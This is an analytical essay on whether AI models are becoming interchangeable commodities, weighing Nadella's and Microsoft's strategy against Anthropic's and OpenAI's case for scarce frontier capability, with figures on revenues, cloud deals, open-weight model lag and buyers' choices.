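Stigler's reasoning can be illustrated with a washing machine that sellers offer at anything from $100 to $200, with every price in between equally likely. A shopper who asks one seller will pay $150 on average. The lowest of two quotes averages about $133, the lowest of three $125 and the lowest of four $120. The second quote therefore saves about $17, the third about $8 and the fourth $5. If each quote takes $6 worth of the shopper's time, it makes sense to stop after three. If prices ranged only from $100 to $120, the second quote would save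 about $3, and the shopper should take the first offer. Searching is worthwhile when prices vary a lot and the purchase is large.

Nadella applies this to a model's capability and the effort spent on a task. Each step up costs more, and beyond some point the improvement is worth less than it costs. So a company should use its best models where results vary and the stakes are high, and cheap ones elsewhere. He writes that the return on extra capability is already small for many well-defined business tasks, and that automating a routine workflow doesn't require a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

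Nadella's main example is a system that Microsoft built with the consumer goods company Unilever to process trade claims. The team started with a frontier model, built a benchmark, and collected claims data and records of the system at work. They then tuned open-weight models until they achieved comparable results on the benchmark at a fraction of the cost. He points out that trade claims don't become harder to process when a lab releases a new model.

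Some tasks don't need a language model. For these, Microsoft and its customers use what Nadella calls decision engines, small classifiers that choose from a fixed set of options in milliseconds. One use is deciding whether to call a larger model. GitHub's Copilot Fusion instead combines several models on one programming task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had just ranked it first in its index of coding agents, and Nadella credits the result to the whole system rather than any single model.

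凤凰网科技's *纳德拉：AI竞争的下半场，赢家不是用AI最多的企业* (2026) reports Nadella's conclusion that as models improve and get cheaper, access to an advanced one will give a company no advantage over its competitors. He expects the advantage to come from the company's evaluations, private knowledge and feedback.

The Unilever case is plausible, but Microsoft helped build the system and Nadella gives neither the costs nor the error rates. It's also a favourable case, because the task is narrow, repetitive and easy to check. The comparison with Stigler works best for tasks like this. A shopper can see that the third quote is lower than the second, but a company often can't tell that a cheap model has missed something unless it pays for a better model, or a person, to check.

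Companies that follow Nadella's own method would also keep using the frontier labs' models. He tells companies to start with the most capable model they have, so they learn what a good result looks like, and to keep sending it the difficult cases. He also predicts that cheaper intelligence will let companies redesign their work entirely. The redesigned work may be harder than processing trade claims, and frontier models could then be worth paying for again. So his argument is much stronger if companies mostly use AI to do existing work more cheaply than if they mostly use it for work that nobody could do before.

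### What Microsoft has done about it

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft released seven of its own models under the name MAI. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft wanted models built from the ground up, with a "clean lineage", so that it could license them to companies for further training. Microsoft is trying to depend less on OpenAI, but it still benefits from OpenAI's lead. Nadella said that some of Microsoft's performance gains come at the very end of the process from a form of distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Microsoft does this using its rights to OpenAI's technology.

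The early MAI models were well behind the frontier. In November 2025 Dwarkesh Patel told Nadella that Microsoft's latest text model ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Nadella replied that he didn't want to use computing power to copy what OpenAI had already given Microsoft. A year later Microsoft said its next steps were a base model called MAI Base 2 and a training system called Rocket. Rocket can run for weeks or months and teaches models to finish tasks with fewer tokens. O'Shei (2026), in *Outcome per dollar becomes the frontier metric*, thinks customers will welcome this but wonders whether the savings will last once the models are used on real company data that differs from their training data.

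Nadella also told Stratechery about an agent for the American farm cooperative Land O'Lakes, where a model with 5 billion parameters delivered the same outcome as one with 500 billion. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses, so the small model might need about a hundredth of the computing. The difference could be smaller, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Like the Unilever example, this is one task that Microsoft chose to present.

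Microsoft's own offer contains an awkward exception to interchangeability. Nadella agreed with the interviewer that companies could customise only MAI models at this deeper level. A company that accepts the offer keeps its evaluations and data, but its trained model is a Microsoft one. To move to another lab's model, it would have to repeat the training, if that lab allowed such training.

Microsoft's use of its data centres is better evidence of its beliefs than its models are, because that use has cost the company money. Nadella divides the computing between Azure's customers, Microsoft's own products and its research. In the second half of 2024 Microsoft gave up sites it had planned to lease. Dylan Patel estimated in 2025 that this cut its expected 2028 capacity from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about 9.5, and that Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size, would overtake it by the end of 2027.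 Oracle was earning gross margins of about 35% on this business.

Nadella told Patel that he hadn't wanted to be "a hoster for one company". He expects any AI company as large as OpenAI to end up running its own data centres. He also thinks it's dangerous to design data centres around one lab's models, because a single new idea in model design could make the whole network layout obsolete. In June 2026 he told Stratechery that Microsoft was refusing to sell raw GPU capacity to new labs, though selling it would have been an easy way to raise Azure's revenue while computing was scarce. According to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Nadella said on the October earnings call that "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" are not a business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Copilot's move from OpenAI's models alone to a mix. Copilot's router now handles 90% of queries.

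This conduct suggests that Nadella believes what he says about not depending on one lab, but Microsoft depends on OpenAI more than his remarks imply. The revenue that business customers have contracted for but Microsoft hasn't yet earned rose by about $285 billion (73%) in the year to September 2026, to $677 billion. OpenAI made its $250 billion commitment during that year, so it may account for most of the increase.

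### One model that learns from everyone

Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Nadella that a future model might learn on the job as people do, which is the possibility that most damages Nadella's argument. Today's models learn little from their work after release. Thousands of copies of such a future model could work in different companies and pool what they learn, so the most widely used model would improve fastest and attract still more users.

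Nadella accepted the conclusion, saying that if one model is the most widely deployed in the world, sees all the data and learns continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop". In the contract-checking example, V would then rise every day while W stayed the same, and the lab could charge more each year.

He doubts this will happen. Companies already use several models for coding, and he expects them to use different models for different purposes, as they do with databases. He grants that a model will gain something from the data it sees, but says it won't do so in every field, country and type of customer at once. This is a reasonable guess, but the comparison with databases is weak, because a database doesn't get better at one company's work by storing another's records.

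The danger also helps explain the essays that followed, in which Nadella advises companies to keep their corrections, tests and records to themselves and divide their work among several labs. If enough companies did this, it would help prevent a model from learning every job in the economy, the one outcome he admits would defeat him.

### Advice from the owner of Azure

Sofi objects that the advice also directs money to Microsoft. A learning loop needs data storage, tools to train models and computing to run them, and Microsoft sells all of these through Azure whichever model the customer picks. As a company builds its loop on Azure, its data and software come to depend on Azure's services. After a two-year investigation, Britain's competition regulator found that technical barriers, fees for taking data out and software licensing lock customers into their existing clouds. A company that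 follows the advice could therefore become locked into Azure even though it can change models freely, a risk Nadella's essay doesn't mention.

Other critics have noticed the same interest. *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger* describes Nadella as the chief executive "most commercially exposed" to a future in which companies keep their knowledge outside his cloud. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, finds the December essay strong but convenient for Microsoft, which offers Copilot. קאהאן (2026), in *פתאום היא נגד מונופולים*, adds that the billions Microsoft put into OpenAI helped create the concentration Nadella now criticises.

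The best reply is that customers can check the advice for themselves. A law firm can run 500 of its own contracts through two models to see which is better value, whatever Nadella's motives. Sofi agrees that the advice is worth taking, because a company that can change models is less exposed to any one lab's price rises. The money saved on models also doesn't automatically go to Microsoft, because Azure competes with Amazon's and Google's clouds. As long as customers can move between the three, they should keep much of the saving.

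That last condition is the weak point, and Sofi proposes applying Nadella's test to the cloud as well, by asking whether a company could remove Azure, and not only the model, without losing what it has learned. A company can make this easier by keeping its data in portable formats and using a second cloud where practical. From January 2027, European Union law will also stop cloud providers from charging customers to take their data out, although a company that leaves may still have to rebuild its data systems and retrain the people who run them.

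## The independent labs' case for scarce frontier capability

If most companies took Nadella's advice, Anthropic and OpenAI could charge little more for their models than the models cost to run. Both labs are betting that customers will keep paying extra for the best model they can get. In the contract-checking example, they expect V − W, the gap between what the service is worth with the best model and with the next best, to stay large. There are four main arguments that it will. Some hold if a small group of labs stays ahead of everyone else, but others hold only if one lab stays ahead of the group.

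### Hard tasks are worth more than routine ones

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to Dwarkesh Patel and compared a model helping someone whose Mac has stopped working with a model telling a drug company to move a ring of atoms from one end of a molecule to the other. The second answer could be worth tens of millions of dollars. If each answer takes a hundred tokens, each would cost less than a cent at Anthropic's list prices, though the second may need a lot of reasoning first.

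Long tasks give the best model a further advantage, because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent can't recover from a mistake, and the best model gets 99.5% of steps right while a cheaper one gets 99%. They would complete a ten-step job 95% and 90% of the time, respectively, and a 100-step job 61% and 37% of the time. If the short job is worth $20 to the customer and the long one $10,000, the better model adds about $1 of expected value to the first and $2,400 to the second. Real agents often notice and fix their mistakes, which can narrow the gap, but a better model may also be better at that.

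Anthropic's prospectus describes a future in which millions of copies of Claude work at once on open-ended assignments that can last for weeks, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

In July 2026 the investor Gavin Baker thought the market still favoured the labs. MBI Deep Dives' *Defending the Enterprise Castle from the Model Layer* quotes his view that cheap models, mostly open ones, probably produced most of the tokens, but that most of the economic value still went to the most intelligent models. This is an estimate, but Baker gave it while making the opposite case, in a post explaining how much infrastructure companies would gain if customers moved to cheaper models.

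However, a valuable task doesn't guarantee the lab a high price. If three labs' models can all find the right place for the ring of atoms, the drug company can bargain for a lower price by threatening to switch labs. Frontier labs can therefore face price competition from one another even when cheap models can't do the task. They also need to keep finding harder tasks, since next year's cheap model may do what only the best can do now. Anthropic itself doesn't expect customers to use its best model for everything. It sells five families of models that balance capability, cost and speed differently, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

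### Buyers move to each better model

Nadella expects a company to start with the best model and then move its work to cheaper ones, but the labs expect customers to find new uses for each better model and spend more. Anthropic's accounts fit the labs' expectation. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as in the earlier period. About 250 of them had each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months.

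These figures show that customers wanted far more of Anthropic's models, but not that they turned down cheaper alternatives. A company could spend nine times as much on Claude while increasing its use of open-weight models even faster.

The third quarter of 2026 is a better test, because Anthropic's models seem to have lost ground. Mowshowitz (2026) describes a rough patch in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, when people disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. Percentage growth was likely to slow at that size, but the dollar increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

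Other factors could explain part of this. Mowshowitz mentions seasonal demand and problems over how Anthropic retains data from Fable. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so without them, and with the same usage, the increase would have been about $6 billion.

If weaker models did cause the slowdown, buyers care about quality and will leave a lab that falls behind, so a lab that relies on customers who always want the best model has to keep building it. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers with no long-term commitment, according to Franzen. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that some companies were already considering cheaper models in June and choosing more carefully which tokens to use for which tasks.

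### A lead that compounds

A lab would be safer if being ahead helped it to get further ahead. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes two self-reinforcing loops. In one, growing use of Claude helps Anthropic improve it, and in the other, growing use pays for more research. The first loop becomes much stronger if Claude does the research itself, by writing the training code, running experiments and helping to build its successor. People in the industry call this "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

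Faster research can widen the capability gap between two labs even if the time between them stays the same. Suppose one lab is six months ahead, and both improve by 20 points a year on some scale of capability. The gap is 10 points. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of research at the leading lab, and does the same for the follower when it reaches that level six months later. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap is now 20 points. Customers pay for the difference in capability, so the leader can charge more.

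For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader needs something the follower can't get. It could use its extra revenue to buy more chips. It could also keep its best model for its own researchers, since rivals may use the model in their research if the lab sells it to everyone.

Anthropic says its models are already speeding up its work. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that coding models had made the company perhaps 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. According to Rijo, Anthropic added to its prospectus in November that it may "imminently" reach a level its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

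Narayanan and Kapur think it highly implausible that one lab will pull away like this. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier and that the main methods of building models have spread quickly between labs. This is good evidence about the period when people did nearly all the research, but weaker evidence about a period when models do much of it. Still, if research sped up at all three labs at about the same time, they would continue to compete with one another, and the speedup would hurt the makers of cheap models most.

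### Training the model and the harness together

The fourth argument is that a lab can make a better product than a company that buys a model and builds software around it. During reinforcement learning, the lab trains a coding agent inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. If the lab sells that same harness, the model learns to use the same tools it will have in the product.

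Suppose that to edit a file, a model must write the old line and the new one in the lab's harness, but a numbered list of changes in an outside company's harness. A model that has practised the first format millions of times will probably make more mistakes in the second. The lab can also adapt the harness to the model. If its agent often loses track of which tests it has run, the lab can add a tool that keeps a list, and train the next model to use it. An outside company can add the tool but usually can't retrain the model.

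Claude Code is Anthropic's best commercial evidence that frontier capability is scarce. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its public launch in mid-2025 and had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. But Anthropic pays only the production cost of its tokens, while outside makers of coding tools pay the prices it charges. Claude Code's success therefore can't show how much of its advantage came from training and how much from cheaper tokens. The success of GitHub's Copilot Fusion also suggests that a company can sometimes do very well without tying its harness to a single model.

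The labs also gain when a better model finishes a job in fewer steps. Huxiu reports that, according to Anthropic, customers pay about 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. The price per token fell by only 20%. If both figures apply to the same work, the new model uses about a quarter fewer tokens per task. A rival that sells cheaper tokens may therefore have a smaller price advantage per task than per token.

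### What the two labs sell

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Most of it came through the API and, increasingly, from programmers using Claude Code. Anthropic has never sold advertising. Customers who pay by usage supplied 83% of revenue in 2025, according to Huxiu, and a similar share in the first half of 2026. A company's bill therefore rises as it gives Claude Code more of its programming.

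OpenAI grew mainly through ChatGPT, for which it sells subscriptions to both the public and businesses. In early 2026 it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapur write that OpenAI has recently put more effort into selling to businesses, but that its consumer product still makes it a different kind of company from Anthropic.

The labs' revenue figures aren't directly comparable, because the labs record sales through clouds differently. When a customer spends $1 on Claude through a cloud, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through Azure, about 20 cents of each dollar, according to Patience. If the clouds still keep about 16 cents of each dollar on roughly half of Anthropic's sales, leaving out their share would lower Anthropic's total by only about 8%.

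The difference in products matters more if models become interchangeable. Suppose a business buys $20 of tokens from Anthropic that cost $3 to produce. If rivals offer equally good models at cost, Anthropic has to lower its price towards $3 and loses most of its $17 profit. A ChatGPT subscriber also pays $20, but for a familiar assistant that keeps a record of past conversations. As long as that subscriber stays, OpenAI keeps collecting the fee. It might also save money by using another company's cheap model and spending less on training.

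Some people stay with an assistant for reasons largely unrelated to its capability. After OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users who were attached to its manner protested until the company brought it back. Narayanan and Kapur use this case to illustrate how customers become tied to a product. ChatGPT also has many users who pay nothing, and OpenAI loses less money on each of them when its model is cheaper to run.

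OpenAI therefore has some of a platform's interests, but these are limited because cheap models would also let Google and Meta offer equally good assistants to their huge existing audiences.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

A company with the interests of a platform business has a reason to give models away, and OpenAI did so in August 2025. It released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, under a licence that let anyone modify them and sell services built on them. OpenAI said the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, a small reasoning model it was then selling by the token.

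A lab that earned money only by selling tokens would have had a strong reason not to release the free model, since it competed with one of OpenAI's paid models. The release fits the idea that OpenAI could afford it because of ChatGPT. But two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a more capable model, and kept its weights private. It gave away a model for routine work and kept the best one scarce, which is also the strategy implied by the first of the labs' arguments.

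The release has other explanations too. Chinese labs were already publishing strong open-weight models, so OpenAI may have given up only sales that it expected to lose anyway. It also wanted developers around the world to build on American models. And the release gave it a way into Amazon's cloud, which offered the models on the first day, while Azure had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API. So the release is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed OpenAI's bet. Releasing GPT-5's weights would have been much stronger evidence.

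### Suppliers, resellers and shareholders

A lab with a scarce model still has to run it somewhere and get it to customers. Anthropic relies on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for both, and all three have also invested in it or agreed to. The table's data on computing contracts and investments come from Huxiu, except that Google's contract is updated using Rijo and Microsoft's investment comes from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

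| Company | Computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy | Investment in Anthropic | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | About $10 billion in 2026, up to $30 billion more, and a right to buy up to $10 billion of shares in the stock-market listing | Resells Claude; competes with its Gemini models |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $6.2 billion in convertible notes in 2023 and 2024, about $5 billion in 2026, and up to $20 billion more | Resells Claude; makes its own models |
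| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | Resells Claude and uses it in Copilot; makes its own models |

The contracts have grown quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic's commitment to Azure was $30 billion. Amazon made its latest investment in April 2026 and will pay the additional $20 billion only if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, according to AllMind. Google's additional $30 billion also depends on milestones.

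Anthropic admits in its prospectus that these overlapping roles could create conflicts of interest, Huxiu reports. Such conflicts could affect how much computing Anthropic gets, what it pays and whose work comes first when capacity is short. For example, Google could use a scarce chip to run Gemini, to run Claude for a Google Cloud customer, or to fill an order from Anthropic. Anthropic has sought more computing than its cloud suppliers would provide, according to Franzen.

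The investments give the cloud companies some reason to treat Anthropic well. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its stake in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). But a minority stake gives a lab limited protection, as with Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Google held only about 14% of Anthropic in mid-2026, according to The State of AI, so it would still gain by shifting profit from the lab to itself.

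The cloud companies' shares in Anthropic give them little direct control. Anthropic's strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry almost no voting rights, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). So the cloud companies' influence comes mainly from supplying computing power and reaching customers.

Anthropic's main defence is to use several suppliers. Huxiu reports that it runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and that its software moves work to whichever offers the best value. It also rents computing from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic has begun to build up its own infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, which includes $161.2 billion of leases connected with the chip company Broadcom. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company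 plans to set up its own data centres.

By early November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895 billion, according to Rijo. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although the payments are spread over as long as two decades. If models become interchangeable, customers will be free to leave, but Anthropic will still owe much of this money. Kahn warns about this mismatch.

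OpenAI began with a single cloud and has been adding others. In March 2025 it agreed to buy $11.9 billion of computing from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, and by September their contracts had reached $22.4 billion. That same month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had signed a contract with Oracle for about $300 billion over roughly five years. After the October agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI agreed in November to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, giving it a financial interest in both independent labs, and the two companies added $100 billion to their computing contract.

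Both labs now sell through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. In the contract-checking example, a lab with the only frontier model keeps the whole 70 when many equal platforms compete to sell it. Three large clouds compete less than that, and a shortage of computing weakens their competition further, but selling through all three should still make it harder for any one of them to demand a larger share of a lab's revenue.

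### From tokens to finished work

The labs are also moving into applications that they sell directly to customers. Anthropic now sells Claude Code for programmers, Claude Cowork for office work, and products for security, design and science. MBI Deep Dives reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell legal products, Claude for Legal and Codex for Legal, which compete with specialists such as Harvey and Legora. The law firm from the earlier examples could now buy its contract checking straight from a lab. If the specialists buy models from a lab that also competes with them, they are in roughly the same position as Anthropic is with Google.

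Both labs have also set up joint ventures that sell services much like a consultancy's. A project begins with the lab's engineers meeting the customer's IT staff. An engineer might spend weeks learning how an insurer handles claims, then connect the model to the insurer's records and rewrite the steps that staff follow. The work brings in fees and makes the lab's model harder to remove.

Narayanan and Kapur describe Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first release from a major AI company to work like a digital employee rather than a tool. An agent that works with every team in a company learns things that nobody has written down, such as which supplier always delivers late. If the company can't transfer that knowledge to another lab's agent, they argue, it has an employee it effectively can't fire. The possible market is also much larger than the market for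 software, because companies spend far more on wages. But Narayanan and Kapur expect customers to resist for the same reasons.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence". One way to do this is to charge for results. Suppose a company spends $6 to have a person answer a customer's complaint, and an agent can do it with 10 cents' worth of tokens. A lab that charges $1 for each complaint it resolves earns ten times what it would from selling the tokens, and the company still saves $5. Friar also mentioned licensing and agreements based on intellectual property, which could include royalties on a new drug.

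Charging for results doesn't remove competition, though. If another lab's agent is just as good, the labs will undercut each other and push the price towards 10 cents, as they would with tokens. Narayanan and Kapur therefore see charging for results as a way to earn more from customers who already find it hard to leave.

They also think results will be hard to measure. A company that pays for each resolved complaint has a reason to combine three complaints into one, and a lab has a reason to close complaints it hasn't solved. Results also vary between industries and firms, and the labs don't yet have enough staff working alongside customers to track them.

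In office software, the labs compete with companies that have a large distribution advantage. Microsoft can add Copilot to a contract that a customer was going to renew anyway, and Google can do the same with Gemini. The customer may feel that the AI costs nothing extra, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have to persuade the same customer to make a separate purchase.

### Whether the move concedes the argument

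The labs' push into legal software and consulting might seem odd if frontier models will stay scarce. Narayanan and Kapur think the labs know that competition will drive the price of tokens towards cost, and are moving into products to avoid that squeeze. MBI Deep Dives similarly writes that a company will expand into neighbouring businesses when it can no longer rely on its pricing power. On this view, the labs agree with Nadella that models will become commodities, whatever they tell investors.

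The labs can reasonably reply that owning the product is profitable even when the model is scarce. In Cournot's version of the contract-checking example, one company that owned both layers made about 12% more profit than two separate monopolists combined, and charged customers less. A lab with the only frontier model would therefore have good reason to build products. Products also let it train the model and harness together and charge more for work that is worth more.

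The timing fits this reply better than it fits a retreat. Anthropic launched Claude Code and its later products while its gross margin was rising, so falling margins can't have forced it to, though it may have been preparing for them to fall. Moving into products makes sense either way, so it is weak evidence of which outcome the labs expect.

Their choice of models for those products could reveal more. Microsoft's Copilot switches between suppliers, which fits the view that models are interchangeable. Anthropic builds Claude Code around its own models, and if it began sending much of the work to other developers' cheap models, it would be accepting Nadella's view. According to Narayanan and Kapur, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert instead expects the frontier labs to let their API businesses decline to protect their more profitable products. A lab would have little reason to do that unless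 it thought other companies couldn't easily find a substitute for its model.

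## How closely cheaper models follow the best, and whether buyers settle for them

A lab can charge extra for its best model only until a cheaper model does the same work. To measure how long that takes, researchers check how much earlier a closed model first reached an open-weight model's test score.

### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The labs may have had models this good for some time before releasing them, but customers can't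 buy unreleased models.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into its Capabilities Index. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap of 8 points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

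The lag is also longer on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train on a public test's questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises a model's score more than its ability. The private tests may also cover harder skills.

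If only a couple of labs have a new capability in January, anyone can probably download a model with roughly the same scores on public tests by early summer. On work that no public test covers, a downloadable model may take until autumn to catch up.

### Whether the gap is widening

A single day's figure is misleading, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It's fairer to compare models at release, and Raschka gives these figures:

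| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

There's no obvious trend in this list, which begins in July 2024. Before that, open models were catching up. On a combination of four benchmarks by SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months earlier.

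Since then the gap may have grown slightly. Epoch AI's average was three months and 7 points, and is now four months and 8 points. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But in Raschka's figures R1 has one of the longer lags, so the choice of tests affects the measured gap about as much as the trend does.

A model's standing can change a lot within weeks. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic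 and OpenAI had released new flagships in between. Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable.

Predictions that open models were about to catch up have done badly. In *Prediction*, Dborin named 3 December 2026 as the day someone would release an open model at the frontier, but on that day Raschka found the best one 93 days behind. The frontier labs haven't pulled away either, despite spending much more on computing. This surprised the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*.

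A steady lag can still mean a growing gap in capability, if research speeds up as the labs expect.

### How followers catch up

Following is cheaper than leading because the leader pays for all the failed experiments, while a follower can often see which one worked. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, with a paper explaining how to train such a model.

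A follower can also improve a model it already has instead of training a new one from scratch. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 a great deal of extra reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work and changing how it handles long texts, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

Distillation is the most direct shortcut for a company trying to catch up. The company sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to produce the same answers. DeepSeek's R1 paper includes a good test of this method. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, so that it had to learn by trial and error which reasoning led to right answers, and trained another copy on solutions written by R1. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first copy got 47% right and the second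 got 72.6%.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its distilled models. If each example ran to 5,000 tokens, a company copying a stronger model this way would need 4 billion tokens of that model's output. At Opus 5.5's list price, those tokens would cost $80,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

The labs try to prevent distillation. They forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, and they hide or summarise much of the reasoning, so a model trained on those outputs gets the answers without all the steps that led to them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show how much of those companies' progress came from distillation. Microsoft can distil OpenAI's models openly,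 because its agreement with OpenAI allows it.

Distillation probably works less well for long jobs. If a student model makes a mistake partway through, it ends up in a situation the teacher never faced, so the teacher's records don't show how to recover. The student then needs its own practice, in an environment that someone has to build. Nobody outside a lab can distil a model the lab hasn't released, so distillation can shorten cheaper models' lag but can't eliminate it.

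Lambert thinks the closed labs might pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A competitor with few users would find that hard to copy. He expects open models to spread mainly in repetitive automation.

### What buyers chose in 2025

The best evidence on what customers do with these choices comes from a December 2025 working paper by Demirer and colleagues, which also led to a 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft, and a third works at both Amazon and Boston University.

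Most of the researchers' data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of models through one connection. They collected prices from July 2023 and daily use from January 2025. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. The researchers matched each model to its score on the Intelligence Index. Only about half of the models had scores, but those models produced 87% of the tokens. To study how individual companies behaved, the researchers used Azure's records up to June 2025.

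The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But the average price that buyers paid hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Buyers used the falling prices to get better models. In January, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by the end of the year the median was 0.44.

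This fits the labs' view that customers trade up, but most didn't trade up to the best models. In December 2025 the most capable model scored above 0.7, while nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or below. Models used for programming had the highest average score, 0.51, and those used for translation had the lowest, 0.32. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.16 for legal work, so they don't seem to pay more just because the subject is serious.

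Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same measured intelligence. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, but in their monthly figures it rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December. By either account, most tokens came from closed models, which cost several times as much as open ones with the same score. If open models supplied a quarter of the tokens at a tenth of the price, they received about 3% of the money.

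One possible reason is that the scores miss real differences in quality. Another is that buyers worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand. Quality differences would help the labs for as long as they last, but buyers' worries could fade as companies get used to open models.

The researchers attribute the fall in open models' share after August largely to Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI that was also cheap, and free in at least one popular coding app. So buyers will take a cheap closed model instead of a cheap open one, and the low open share doesn't mean they were refusing cheap models.

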